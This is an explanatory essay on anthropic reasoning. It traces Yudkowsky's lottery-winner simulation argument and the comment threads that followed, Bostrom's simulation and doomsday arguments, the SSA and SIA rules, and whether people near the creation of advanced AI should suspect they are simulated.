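# Yudkowsky's "Real-Life Anthropic Weirdness" and what an improbable place in history is evidence of

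## The lottery winner who suspects a simulation

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer in a particular place and time. Cosmologists apply it to the constants of physics, and philosophers to the likely lifespan of the human species. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Real-Life Anthropic Weirdness*, a short post published on 5 April 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning, applies it to lottery winners. Yudkowsky argued that a person who wins a big jackpot may have good reason to suspect that the world is a simulation, and that the winner cannot share this reason with anyone else.

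The post is about lottery winners and doesn't mention history. In the comments, readers applied the idea to people with an improbable place in history. They asked how strongly Barack Obama should suspect a simulation, and then how strongly people near the Singularity should. The Singularity is their word for the creation of machine intelligence far beyond the human level and the upheaval that follows. The lottery is the easier case because its odds are exact.

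Yudkowsky's post grew out of a joke. He had written that, statistically speaking, lottery winners don't exist, because nobody would ever come across one without selective reporting. A reader called CronoDAS objected that a grandmother's neighbour had won, though the jackpot was modest. Yudkowsky answered that on a large enough web forum somebody else's grandmother's neighbour will have won, "Just not your own grandmother's neighbor." That is true for almost everyone who reads it, but it is false for CronoDAS and even more clearly false for the neighbour. The post is about the neighbour's predicament.

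The holodeck hypothesis, as this report will call it, is that one's world is an artificial reality arranged around oneself. A holodeck is a room in *Star Trek* that generates imaginary surroundings. Yudkowsky claims that if this hypothesis deserves a probability "well above" 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, then the lottery winner has "incommunicable good reason to believe they are in a holodeck". The idea is narrower than Nick Bostrom's better-known simulation argument, which depends on the total number of simulated people.

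### Bayes's rule and the position of the observer

Bayes's rule determines how much an observation should change a belief. The new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under that hypothesis than under its rival. For example, a bag holds nine fair coins and one coin with two heads. Somebody draws a coin at random, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The odds that it is the two-headed coin start at 1 to 9. Three heads are certain with that coin and have a 1 in 8 chance with a fair one, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and the new odds are 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%.

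People misapply the rule when they forget how the evidence reached them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* (2002), the opening chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, gives the example of a fishing net. A catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish if smaller fish slip through the mesh. An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind that arises because only some situations contain an observer to report them. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but anyone who wonders about this must live on a planet where it did. The fact therefore fits equally well with such life being rare or common, as long as it was going to evolve somewhere.

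Allowing for such effects requires a rule about which observer one might have been. Bostrom defends one such rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), in a later chapter, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Under SSA, one reasons as if drawn at random from all actual observers in one's reference class. If a hundred prisoners are in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, a prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. The reference class is the set of observers from which the imaginary draw is made, here the prisoners. Rocks don't belong to any reference class, since nobody could be in doubt about whether they are a rock. Bostrom leaves chimpanzees and Neanderthals as borderline cases.

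A rival rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), holds that one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like oneself they contain. Another of Bostrom's examples shows how it differs from SSA. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. On heads it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. A man who wakes in the dark gives tails a probability of 1/2 if he follows SSA, but 1/3 if he follows SIA, because heads produces twice as many men. Then the light comes on and he sees that his beard is black, which was certain on tails and an even chance on heads. His probability for tails rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA.

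Bostrom rejects SIA. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends it by arguing that a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* rejects anthropic reasoning altogether as incoherent and unrelated to the selection effects that statisticians study.

### The calculation

Write H for the holodeck hypothesis and L for winning the lottery. Bayes's rule in full is then

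P(H given L) = P(L given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(L given H) × P(H) + P(L given not-H) × P(not-H)].

Let the chance of winning in an ordinary world be 10⁻⁸ and the prior probability of a holodeck be 10⁻⁶. The prior is purely illustrative, as Yudkowsky gave no figure. The probability that a winner is in a holodeck then depends heavily on the chance of winning inside one.

| Chance of winning in a holodeck | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a holodeck after a win |
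|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100,000,000 | about 99% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 | one in a million, as before |

A commenter under the post made the same point, that nobody can finish the calculation without a figure for P(L given H). Another replied that it is enough to know that a win is more probable in a holodeck than outside one. That tells us which way the belief should move but not how far, and the second and third rows differ by as much as a serious suspicion differs from a passing thought.

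The table also shows that Yudkowsky assumes a holodeck makes winning close to certain. His threshold compares the prior alone with 10⁻⁸, but the winner reaches even odds when the prior multiplied by the chance of winning in a holodeck equals 10⁻⁸.

### Why the winner cannot pass it on

Suppose the winner tells a friend. He can inspect the ticket and the bank statement and become as sure as she is that she won, but this doesn't give him her reason to suspect a simulation. Her observation is "I won", which is far more probable in a holodeck built around her than in an ordinary world. He observes that somebody else won, and a holodeck built around him would make that no more probable. He can also rule out a holodeck built around her in which nobody else has a mind, because he has a mind.

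This seems to violate a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same prior, update by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probability for some event, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. They don't need to share their evidence, because a stated probability carries information about the evidence behind it. Two honest reasoners who trust each other's honesty and competence cannot, in Aumann's phrase, agree to disagree.

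However, the theorem presupposes two reasoners, and the winner must consider worlds in which the friend on the telephone is only a simulated voice with nobody behind it. The friend knows that he is conscious, but his saying so gives her no evidence, because a simulated voice would say the same. A commenter in 2009 made this point, remarking that the friend has incommunicable evidence of his own. The case therefore seems to fall outside the theorem's conditions rather than being an exception to it. Another commenter suggested that she could prove her honesty by giving him "root access" to her brain, but he never suspected her of lying.

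Yudkowsky led into all this by way of a thought experiment about quantum immortality, which he thought resembled the lottery case without being a strict analogy. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. The quantum theory of immortality adds a speculative assumption, that people only ever experience the branches in which they survive. Imagine somebody who has come through a very long run of potentially fatal chances. On the theory, the subject was bound to experience survival, and on its rivals survival was fantastically improbable, so the subject has strong evidence for the theory. An onlooker should have expected to see the subject survive with the same tiny probability either way. His likelihood ratio is 1, and he is left with what Yudkowsky calls a miracle. (Several readers pointed out that a sensible onlooker would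 conclude that the danger had never been real.)

### Somebody had to win

The sharpest objection came from Tyrrell McAllister, who denied in the comments that the winner has any special evidence. Everyone, including the winner, observed the same event, in which at most a handful of a huge number of players picked the right numbers, as happens in many weeks. The winner's report that "I won" adds nothing to this, because "I" refers to the winner, and everyone already knows that the winner of the lottery won it.

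This is plainly right for onlookers. With enough tickets and enough draws, startling things happen to somebody. Scientific American describes a woman in Virginia who matched five of six Powerball numbers in a 2012 draw on two tickets, each worth more than a million dollars. It also reports a calculation that a lottery has a better than even chance of drawing the same set of numbers twice within 43 years.

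It is harder to say whether it is right for the winner. We are supposed to reason from the most specific thing we know, and "I won" is more specific than "somebody won". Bostrom discusses this principle in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, another chapter of his book, using an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A gambler walks into a room, sees a double six and infers that the dice must have been rolling for hours. Many earlier rolls would make it more likely that some roll came up double six, but not that the roll he saw would.

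Bostrom also compares someone who wins a lottery with a billion tickets to someone who enters three lotteries with a thousand tickets each and wins them all. Both outcomes have a one in a billion chance, but only the triple win makes anyone suspect a fix. *The Lottery Fallacy, Fine-Tuning, and the Multiverse* (2021) concludes that the fallacy depends on whether some hypothesis other than chance would make the event much more probable, and not on whether we attend to a particular individual. An onlooker has no such hypothesis about a stranger who wins once, because before the draw there was no more reason to suspect a fix in that stranger's favour than in anybody else's. But the winner does have one if she already thought the world might revolve around her.

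McAllister's critics replied that he was assuming what was at issue. In a holodeck, most or all of the other ticket-holders may not be conscious, in which case there never was a pool of people who were equally likely to win. Suppose a holodeck has a hundred million ticket-holders, all conscious, and always gives the jackpot to the one at its centre. A ticket-holder who has no idea who is at the centre has a one in a hundred million chance of winning, the same as in an ordinary world, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and McAllister is right. If only the winner is conscious, the ratio is a hundred million.

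One commenter, whose wife's sister had won a million dollars on a television show, thought the argument untenable because it "seems to require believing that most people" are zombies, beings that behave like people but experience nothing. If other people are conscious, then the rest of the family is in the sister-in-law's simulation too. McAllister eventually conceded that a winner starts with somewhat weaker evidence than a loser that the other players are real, but held that she could make up the difference by studying them closely enough. The reply was that a simulation could run a person in full for just as long as she was looking.

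The 99% also depends on what the figure of one in a million stands for. Suppose it is the probability that reality consists of one solitary holodeck instead of an ordinary world with a hundred million ticket-holders. SSA gives 99% if the reference class is all ticket-holders, because winners make up a hundred-millionth of that class in the ordinary world and all of it in the holodeck. SIA gives one in a million, as McAllister would have. Before the draw, the ordinary world contains a hundred million people in the ticket-holder's position and the holodeck contains one, so SIA divides the odds on the holodeck by a hundred million, and winning multiplies them by the same factor. SSA also gives one in a million if the reference class includes only people who have just won.

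The two rules agree on 99% if the one-in-a-million figure is instead the share of ticket-holders, across everything that exists, who live in a holodeck. Yudkowsky's remark that "most conscious observers observe ridiculously improbable positive events" suggests he was counting observers in a similar way. But the argument then requires many holodecks to actually exist, and the mere possibility that this world is one is not enough.

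### Lucky simulations, hoaxes and misread tickets

The discussion resumed three years later under Abram Demski's *2 Anthropic Questions* (2012), a LessWrong post that took up the lottery argument. Several readers doubted that a simulator would choose a lottery win out of all the possible scenarios. Someone who wanted the inhabitant to know the truth could send an angel to say so, and someone who wanted a good time might prefer a volcano lair.

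Demski replied that a win could be quite improbable in a simulation and still be far more probable than 10⁻⁸. Minds choose what to simulate partly by what interests them, and winning the lottery is the sort of thing they think of, whereas a physical draw is unaffected by anyone's interests. His rough method was to weight simulated worlds by how briefly they can be described in English, and "winning the lottery" is a short phrase. He admitted that he had no estimate of what the method would yield, but his reply is fair. Winning doesn't even have to be more common than losing inside simulations, as the 1% row of the table shows.

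The world's ordinariness seems a more serious difficulty. If holodecks give their occupants improbable good fortune, a winner must explain all the years before the win. Suppose a holodeck provides some marvel in any given year with probability one half. Thirty uneventful years then have a probability of about one in a billion inside a holodeck, and are just what one would expect outside it. This evidence against a holodeck more than cancels the jackpot's evidence for one. The winner could suppose that the simulation began shortly before the draw and came with false memories of a dull past, or that its designer planned only one marvel. Each addition makes the hypothesis more specific and its prior smaller. One of Demski's readers thought that a prior of 10⁻⁸ was already not especially low for a story with so many "ands" in it.

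Other readers asked why a winner would suspect a simulation before a prank. If one ticket in a million makes its holder falsely believe they have won the jackpot, because of a misread digit, last week's results or a practical joke, then false winners outnumber real ones by a hundred to one. In response, a commenter cited the Euromillions lottery, where the odds against a ticket were, by the commenter's figure, 76,275,360 to 1. Winners still claim almost every jackpot, so ordinary people can compare two strings of seven numbers correctly.

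The Euromillions record shows that people who have won can tell that they have. It doesn't show how many people wrongly think they have won, and the commenter admitted not knowing how many mistaken calls the claims line receives. In practice the doubt doesn't last, because the lottery company checks the ticket and pays or refuses. Payment rules out a hoax or a misreading, but not a holodeck, since a holodeck would pay as well. Still, a careful look at a slip of paper is enough to overcome odds of nearly a hundred million to one, so 10⁻⁸ is not so small that every outlandish hypothesis must deserve a higher probability. Someone who says "surely I can't be *that* certain this isn't a simulation" hasn't yet given a reason for the prior they assign to a simulation.

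### What to decide before buying a ticket

Demski bypassed the arithmetic by asking which strategy for forming beliefs a person would want to have before buying the ticket, or what a widely read book on rationality should advise its readers to conclude if they win.

These similar questions have opposite answers on the figures above. A single buyer who accepts the one-in-a-million prior has a 10⁻⁶ chance of being in a holodeck and winning, and a 10⁻⁸ chance of being in an ordinary world and winning. The policy "if I win, I'll believe in the holodeck" is therefore right a hundred times as often as it is wrong. But the book's author should leave the advice out. In an ordinary world with a hundred million ticket-holders, it will lead about one winner per draw to believe something false and perhaps to act on it. It helps only in the one case in a million where the book has a single real reader,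 who lives in a holodeck. The answers differ because of whether the hundred million other buyers count, which is also the root of the disagreement between SSA and SIA.

Demski wrote that, as a society, we would not want lottery winners to go crazy, though the advice would be good for people who really might be living in a simulation. He leaned towards following the advice he would give to others, just as someone might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they would tell everyone else to, but he called that step a "somewhat unjustified leap".

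## People close to the creation of advanced AI

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post extended the argument from lotteries to history by asking how likely Barack Obama should think it is that he is on a holodeck, and how that belief should influence his behaviour. Obama was then in his third month as president. About one American in 300 million holds that office, so the odds against finding oneself president are comparable to the odds against winning a lottery jackpot.

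Another commenter replied that this applied to more people than Obama. The commenter argued that people who simulate others should prefer historically interesting times, and that people who simulate themselves for fun, with their memories blocked, should choose lives close to important events. If the Singularity is coming, it will be the most important event in human history, so everyone alive shortly before it is suspiciously close to it. The commenter had given a few hundred dollars to the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on safe machine intelligence, and estimated that even this modest involvement put a person in the closest millionth of all humans who have ever lived. Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's president, were so close that, in the commenter's view, they should think themselves simulated "with probability ~1". Either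 they really were among the dozen or so people most responsible for how the Singularity would go, or they were posthuman history enthusiasts who had wondered what it was like to run the Singularity Institute.

One reader objected to the figure because everybody they had talked to was confused about anthropic reasoning. The reader thought it would be foolish to be more than about 90% sure that our best method of calculating such probabilities is basically correct. If that method gets 90% of the weight and gives a probability of 100%, and whatever might replace it gives 1%, the overall probability is still about 90%. Doubt about the method removes the near-certainty, but it makes the conclusion improbable only for someone who trusts the method much less than 90%.

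Another reader wondered why somebody designing a life at the centre of the Singularity would not also choose Brad Pitt's looks and Bill Gates's wealth. Others answered that a historical simulation would have to be accurate, and that players don't make their game characters bulletproof because that would be no fun. The reader who had raised the question was unconvinced, because it seemed too convenient to call every shortcoming a deliberate touch of realism. Mediocrity elsewhere in life is evidence against being in a holodeck, just as the lottery winner's uneventful years are.

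### Bostrom's simulation argument

Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument is about everybody. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors, the survivors almost never choose to do so, or we are almost certainly simulated.

The reasoning is a head count. Let p be the share of civilisations that end up running such simulations, and N the average number of complete histories that each of them runs. For every original history there are then p × N simulated ones, and the simulated share of all people with lives like ours is

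pN ÷ (pN + 1).

If one civilisation in 10,000 gets that far and each runs a million histories, pN is 100 and the share is about 99%. The share is small only if p or N is very small, and these cases correspond to the first two possibilities. The last step is that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should set their credence in being simulated equal to the share.

Fame and influence don't appear in the formula. A complete simulation of this century contains one copy of Obama and one copy of each janitor in Des Moines, so the ratio of copies to originals is the same for all of them. Yudkowsky therefore has no more reason than his neighbours to think he is simulated, unless simulators pay special attention to people like him. The argument also doesn't show that anyone is simulated, since, as Bostrom writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, it doesn't tell us which of the three possibilities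 holds. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and tends to avoid naming a number.

### How much a special position adds

Suppose 10¹¹ people live before the decisive event and 1,000 of them are close to it. Someone starts with 1% credence that there are also 1,000 simulations and 99% that there are none. In the first case, each simulation contains only the 1,000 people near the event, so 1,000 simulations would add a million simulated people.

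Under SSA, let the reference class be everyone who lives before the event or in a simulation of that time. The chance of finding oneself near the event is then one in a hundred million without simulations and about one in 100,000 with them. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1,000, which raises the 1% credence in simulations to about 91%. If the simulations instead cover all of history evenly, people near the event make up the same share of observers either way, so the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 1%. The table also gives results for people elsewhere in history and for SIA.

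| Credence that the simulations exist | Simulations of the 1,000 only | Simulations of all history |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, person near the event | 91% | 1% |
| SSA, person elsewhere in history | 1% | 1% |
| SIA, person near the event | 91% | 91% |
| SIA, person elsewhere in history | 1% | 91% |

SIA favours the simulations of all history because they contain so many people, but it does so equally for everyone. Under both rules, a special position is evidence of being in a simulation only if simulators oversample that position.

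The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it adds much even then. If Donald Trump and a janitor both put 60% on something preventing mass simulation, neither can put more than 40% on being simulated. If they also expect that, without such an obstacle, there will be a hundred simulations of all history and an enormous number of extra ones about Trump, the janitor's credence in being simulated is already 39.6%. The extra simulations can therefore make Trump's at most 0.4 percentage points higher.

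Carlsmith's example holds the 60% fixed, whereas in the table one's position changes the credence that simulations exist. That change is fragile under SSA because it depends on who is in the reference class. A civilisation able to run the simulations will probably have many descendants. If 10¹⁵ of them are added to the class in the world with simulations, people near the event make up only one in a billion of the class there. Being near the event is then evidence against the simulations, and the 1% credence in them falls to about 0.1%. SIA still gives 91%, but many philosophers distrust SIA because it favours populous worlds so strongly.

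### Why anyone would simulate the makers of AI

The 2009 commenters assumed that posterity would find the period interesting. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a later LessWrong post, gives the simulators a practical motive. A superintelligent AI that expects to meet others like itself, as rivals or trading partners, would want to know what they value. It cannot visit them, so it simulates how such AIs come into being, many times with slightly different starting conditions. To save effort, it most often runs the moments that most affect the outcome, including the thoughts of the first people who try to influence what an AI will want. The post excludes researchers who only make AI more capable, on the grounds that they have less effect on its eventual character. According to the post, this part of the argument "remains shaky".

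The economist James Miller and the writer Alexey Turchin developed the idea in *Our Reality* (April 2025). Their simulator is a paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI that pursues an arbitrary goal with all the resources it can get. It studies evolved minds first because they have far fewer possible kinds than artificial minds do. To save computing power, it fakes most of the cosmos and most of human history, and many apparent people may have no experiences. Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or do something that ensures they will never build one. They also expect the simulator to place any glitches where they won't affect the result, so an employee of OpenAI is less likely to notice one than an employee of a malaria charity.

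As one reader pointed out, engineers who simulate a car don't simulate its molecules, and an AI that only needs a rough prediction of what humans would build could run a much coarser model, perhaps with no conscious beings in it. Nobody could find themselves inside such a model, so it wouldn't add to the number of simulated observers. The argument needs simulators that model researchers in enough detail to make them conscious but save computation by leaving out almost everyone else. Defenders reply that decisions are the hard part to predict, so a simulation has to model the brains that make them in detail. That is possible, but nobody knows how much detail a useful forecast requires.

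A commenter under another LessWrong post, *are we so good to simulate*, guessed that simulations run for science or trade make up more than one part in 100,000 of everything there is, weighted by how much each observer counts. The commenter also guessed that perhaps half of these simulations resemble our situation shortly before the Singularity. Half of one in 100,000 is 500 times the one in a hundred million in the example above, so a person among the chosen 1,000 would have reason to worry about being simulated. The comparison is much less clear for somebody who is merely alive today, since several per cent of all the humans ever born are alive today. The commenter called the guess very unconfident and didn't think it justified high confidence in being simulated.

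*Why I think we live in a “simulation”* presents a looser version of the case and adds that the world seems designed to entertain. Its examples include the names of technology executives, such as Altman, read as "alternative to man". A commenter replied that we remember the names that fit and forget the rest, much as someone who remembers only the runs of zeros in a random string will conclude that the string is mostly zeros.

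In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen published a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. By Lermen's account, Alexander thinks it highly probable that we are in a simulation connected with the present state of AI, and thinks the only argument against this is that it is too weird. Lermen gave several other arguments, including that a future superintelligence would have better uses for its resources than simulating people on the toilet. A commenter answered that humans would gladly simulate the origin of life, even though the first cells were far simpler than we are.

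Lermen also argued that most simulated minds would probably live in worlds with obvious signs of being artificial, such as a visible creator or no history, so the lack of such signs here is evidence that this world is real. This doesn't seem to answer Bostrom, who compares only lives that look like ours. A million ancestor simulations would outnumber one original history no matter how many stranger simulations also exist.

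Lermen's best objection is that Alexander's readers are self-selected, not a random sample of humanity. The curiosity that leads people to read essays on anthropic reasoning also leads people into AI research, so being close to the Singularity is fairly common among those who ask the question.

Lermen in effect proposes a smaller reference class than the earlier example used. Suppose that only 100,000 people in real history ever wonder whether their position is suspicious, and that these include all 1,000 who are near the event. The chance of being near it is then 1% without simulations and about 91% with them, so the initial credence of 1% rises to about 48%, instead of the 91% in the earlier example. If only 2,000 people ever wonder, it rises to about 2%. The objection can therefore weaken the argument a great deal, but how much depends on the reference class, and nobody knows how to choose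 one.

### Being wrong about one's importance

The commenter who nominated Yudkowsky and Vassar also mentioned a less exotic explanation in brackets, that perhaps everyone involved was on completely the wrong track and just belonged to the larger group of humans who think they are extremely important. Two readers replied that this was much more probable.

For example, suppose one person in 1,000 wrongly believes they are among the few who will decide humanity's future, and one in 100 million rightly believes it. Among 100 billion people, 100 million would then be wrong and 1,000 right, so about one believer in 100,000 is right. Even if all 1,000 simulations certainly exist, they add only a million believers to the 100 million deluded ones, so someone who knows only that they hold the belief has about a 1% chance of being simulated.

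People usually know more than that. In the 2009 thread, somebody asked how likely it was that ten people at that moment believed they were Barack Obama, and was told that people are wrong about their importance much more often than about who they are. Obama had overwhelming evidence that he was president, and everybody agrees that presidents matter. Yudkowsky could be just as sure that he worked at the Singularity Institute, but much less sure that the Singularity would happen or that his institute would have any effect on it. Lermen makes a similar point about the present. An engineer who raises a service's uptime from 99.2% to 99.3% by approving a change proposed by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is close to the creation of advanced AI but has little influence over how it goes.

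The same difficulty came up in the comments on the post about thinking about AI. One commenter joked that the probability of being called Alex, given that one is called Alex, is 1, since everybody is special in some respect. Someone replied that an observer surveying all of history in advance would have no reason to single out Alex, but would single out the people who shape its most consequential event. The commenter answered that people in many fields believe they are shaping that event, as does almost anyone who sets out to change the world.

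The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar view in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a forum post that mainly argues that the present is probably not that time. MacAskill accepted that people who seem to live at the most influential time are much more likely than others to be in a simulation, because future people would study that time most. Similarly, historians today write far more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. But he treated a simulation as only one way in which "something funny" might be going on, and was reluctant to raise its probability much when there were "more banal hypotheses", such as that the arguments for our importance are weak.

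### What the argument asks of one's priors

All these calculations begin with some credence that the simulations exist, and its source matters a good deal. Carlsmith distinguishes two types of simulation argument, only one of which is meant to derive this credence from our ordinary picture of the world. On that picture, humanity will one day run many simulations, so there are many people like us, most of them simulated, and we don't know whether we are among the simulated ones.

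Carlsmith thinks this argument fails. We build our picture of the world from what we see, down to the particular books on a shelf. Later simulators won't know about those books, so the only person in the picture who sees them is the original. Carlsmith agrees that this objection feels like a cheat. But if a future government permitted only simulations of squid people with tentacles, having no tentacles would seem a good reason to think oneself real, and he can find no difference in principle between lacking tentacles and seeing those books.

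His other type of argument starts from what a person should have believed before seeing anything. In one example, a certain bookshelf will turn up in one of ten histories, one original and nine simulated. Nothing about the books makes the original more likely, so each history should get the same probability, and a person who later sees the shelf should be at most 10% confident of being in the original. The objection does not defeat this version, and Carlsmith prefers it, but it compares different possible worlds and so depends on judgements about which of them were equally likely initially.

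The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026, refuses to grant those judgements. He can't rule out that a café is full of ectoplasmic angels that never interact with ordinary matter, but he doesn't take the idea seriously, and he gives simulations the same negligible prior. He concedes that this begs the question against someone who believes in them, and he doesn't mind. Carlsmith is less dismissive but is also wary, because the argument's conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the evidence. If the number of imagined copies can outweigh any modest prior, then even if all our evidence indicated that simulations are impossible, we would have to think it more likely that we were simulated in some fantastic world containing enough copies of ours.

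### What the belief should change

The person who answered the original question about Obama thought the chance of being simulated should change his decisions very little. Even if Obama is probably on a holodeck, his decisions matter most if he really is president. Suppose he is 99% sure that he is simulated, and that a good decision is worth a million units of benefit if he is real and one unit if he isn't. The real case then contributes 10,000 units to the expected value, and the simulated case contributes about one.

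The simulated case would matter more if one could influence the simulators. Lermen accepts that we may be in a simulation, but objects to proposals to reason or trade with whoever runs it. Those proposals require simulators who are listening and can be persuaded, which is a much stronger claim. Lermen also doubts that simulators who wished us well would have put us here.

MacAskill argued that the case for reducing the risk of extinction is much weaker inside a simulation, since a simulated world probably has a short future, and prolonging it adds no experience overall if the simulators would otherwise have started another. In 2016 the writer Brian Tomasik argued that people who care about the far future underrate immediate help, because there may be many simulated copies of each person. Short-lived simulations have no far future to improve, but if their inhabitants are conscious, a kind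 act does good in every simulation where it is repeated.

Suppose there is one original and 1,000 such copies. Helping the people nearby does one unit of good whether the person helping is the original or a copy, while working for the far future does a million units if that person is the original and nothing otherwise. Someone equally likely to be any of the 1,001 should expect to do one unit of good by helping the people nearby and about 999 by working for the far future. Working for the far future is still better, but by a factor of about a thousand instead of a million, and with a million copies the two would be about equal.

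This treats the choice as though only one person were making it. Copies who reason alike will decide alike, so each is in effect choosing for all 1,001. Immediate help then does 1,001 units of good, and work for the far future does a million. The ratio is the same as before, but the million units are no longer unlikely, because the original is certain to be among those who act. If the copies all decide that they are probably simulated and needn't bother, the original decides the same and the real future is worse. Carlsmith therefore suggests acting as one would want the unsimulated person to act. Miller and Turchin's simulator would also have to allow for such reasoning, since the real researchers might wonder whether they were simulated. A forecast that left this out could be wrong about what they would build.

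## Early humans with a vast future ahead

A commenter on *Real-Life Anthropic Weirdness* mentions in passing the "surprise" of finding yourself on "Ancient Earth" rather than much later in a civilisation's history. If humanity goes on to settle the galaxy, almost everyone who ever lives will live after us. Everybody alive today is in this position, so we can at least discuss it with each other, whereas a lottery winner can't share her evidence.

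Another reader thought cosmology might explain why we find ourselves so early. Under eternal inflation, new universes form at an ever-increasing rate, so young universes always far outnumber old ones. Observers who don't know the date should therefore expect to be early. Someone replied that inflation doesn't imply this. Most writers on the subject have instead asked whether being early is evidence that humanity won't last.

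### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie argued that our early place in history is evidence against a vast future. Roughly 10¹¹ people have lived so far. Suppose two outcomes seem equally likely. Either some disaster kills us fairly soon and there are 2 × 10¹¹ humans in total, or we avoid it and there are 2 × 10¹⁴. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total. A rank near 10¹¹ is therefore 1,000 times more probable if the total is the smaller one, and the odds go from even to 1,000 to 1 in favour of an early end. Somebody who initially thought survival 1,000 times more likely than disaster would now think them equally likely.

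SIA undoes this. The larger total is 1,000 times the smaller one, so SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1 before anyone considers their birth rank. The birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, and the odds return to even.

The physicist Ken Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) defends the cancellation with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin, then fills ten numbered rooms on heads or a thousand on tails, using volunteers from a large pool. If the experimenter picks them all at random, a volunteer who finds herself in a room should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because she was 100 times as likely to be picked on tails. Learning that her room is one of the first ten brings her back to even odds. But if the experimenter had promised to include her whatever happened, she would learn nothing about the coin from being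 in a room, and being in one of the first ten would favour heads by 100 to 1.

The doomsday argument treats each of us like the volunteer who received the promise. Olum objects that the experimenter can make that promise to at most ten people, because there is only room for ten if the coin lands heads, whereas everyone in the real world can reason about their birth rank in the same way.

Olum also describes a strange consequence of the argument, which Bostrom had noticed earlier. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and doing serious but not fatal damage to Earth, and humanity resolves to colonise space on a huge scale if and only if it explodes. With the totals above, the doomsday argument turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an explosion into odds of more than 100 to 1 against. The odds would shift in the same way even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet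 reached Earth. Bostrom thinks the result is less bad than it looks, but Olum reasonably takes it as a sign that the argument is wrong.

Fergus Simpson (2016) doubts that SIA defeats the argument. *Apocalypse Now?* presents a version that gives the same answer under both rules, a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. Simpson argues that a preference for more observers in total needn't favour more observers here. However, a simple count seems to support Olum. If the universe contains equal numbers of short-lived and long-lived civilisations, each has exactly one person with a birth rank of 10¹¹, and anyone with that rank should think their civilisation equally likely to be short-lived or long-lived.

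### What is wrong with each rule

The main objection to SSA is that its results depend on the reference class. In another of Olum's examples, God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. A human who follows SSA has to decide whether she could have been a chimpanzee, even though she knows she isn't one. She should be 99% sure of heads if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 50% sure if they don't.

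Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that this problem is only apparent. They multiply the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person from everyone in the class. In the doomsday case, the first factor is the same for any total large enough to include your birth rank, and the second is one divided by the total, so the smaller total still becomes more probable. A factor like SIA's appears only if they leave your birth rank out of the description, and restoring the rank cancels it. They say that widening the class from *Homo sapiens* to the whole genus *Homo* just changes the question to how many members the genus will have.

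But the choice of class does matter if the class can include non-humans whose number doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ such aliens. If the class includes them, its total is about 1.0 × 10¹⁵ if humanity dies out soon and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ if it doesn't, so the odds in favour of an early end are only 1.2 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 without the aliens. Brewer and colleagues require a class large enough for the question, but both of these classes include every human, so the requirement doesn't settle which one to use.

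The usual objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theories of everything to two, which fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

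A proposal by the statistician Radford Neal has a similar problem. Neal would use everything you know about yourself and ask only how probable it is that such a person exists. Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* explains that the twelfth person ever born is then equally probable whether 15 people or 15 million will live, so being twelfth doesn't favor the smaller total, as the doomsday argument requires. But Brewer and colleagues calculate that, on this method, somebody who had spent her whole life in a cell could be 99.9% sure from her existence alone that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

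Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories were equally likely beforehand, but suggests that they might not have been. Suppose a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, and you refuse, even when he raises the offer to ten million dollars. If you are maximising your expected winnings, you must think he is less likely to pay the more he promises. Olum suggests that a theory should perhaps likewise lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the advantage SIA gives it. He doesn't discuss a drawback of this idea, which is that if we also discount long human futures in proportion to their populations, we get the doomsday argument's conclusion back.

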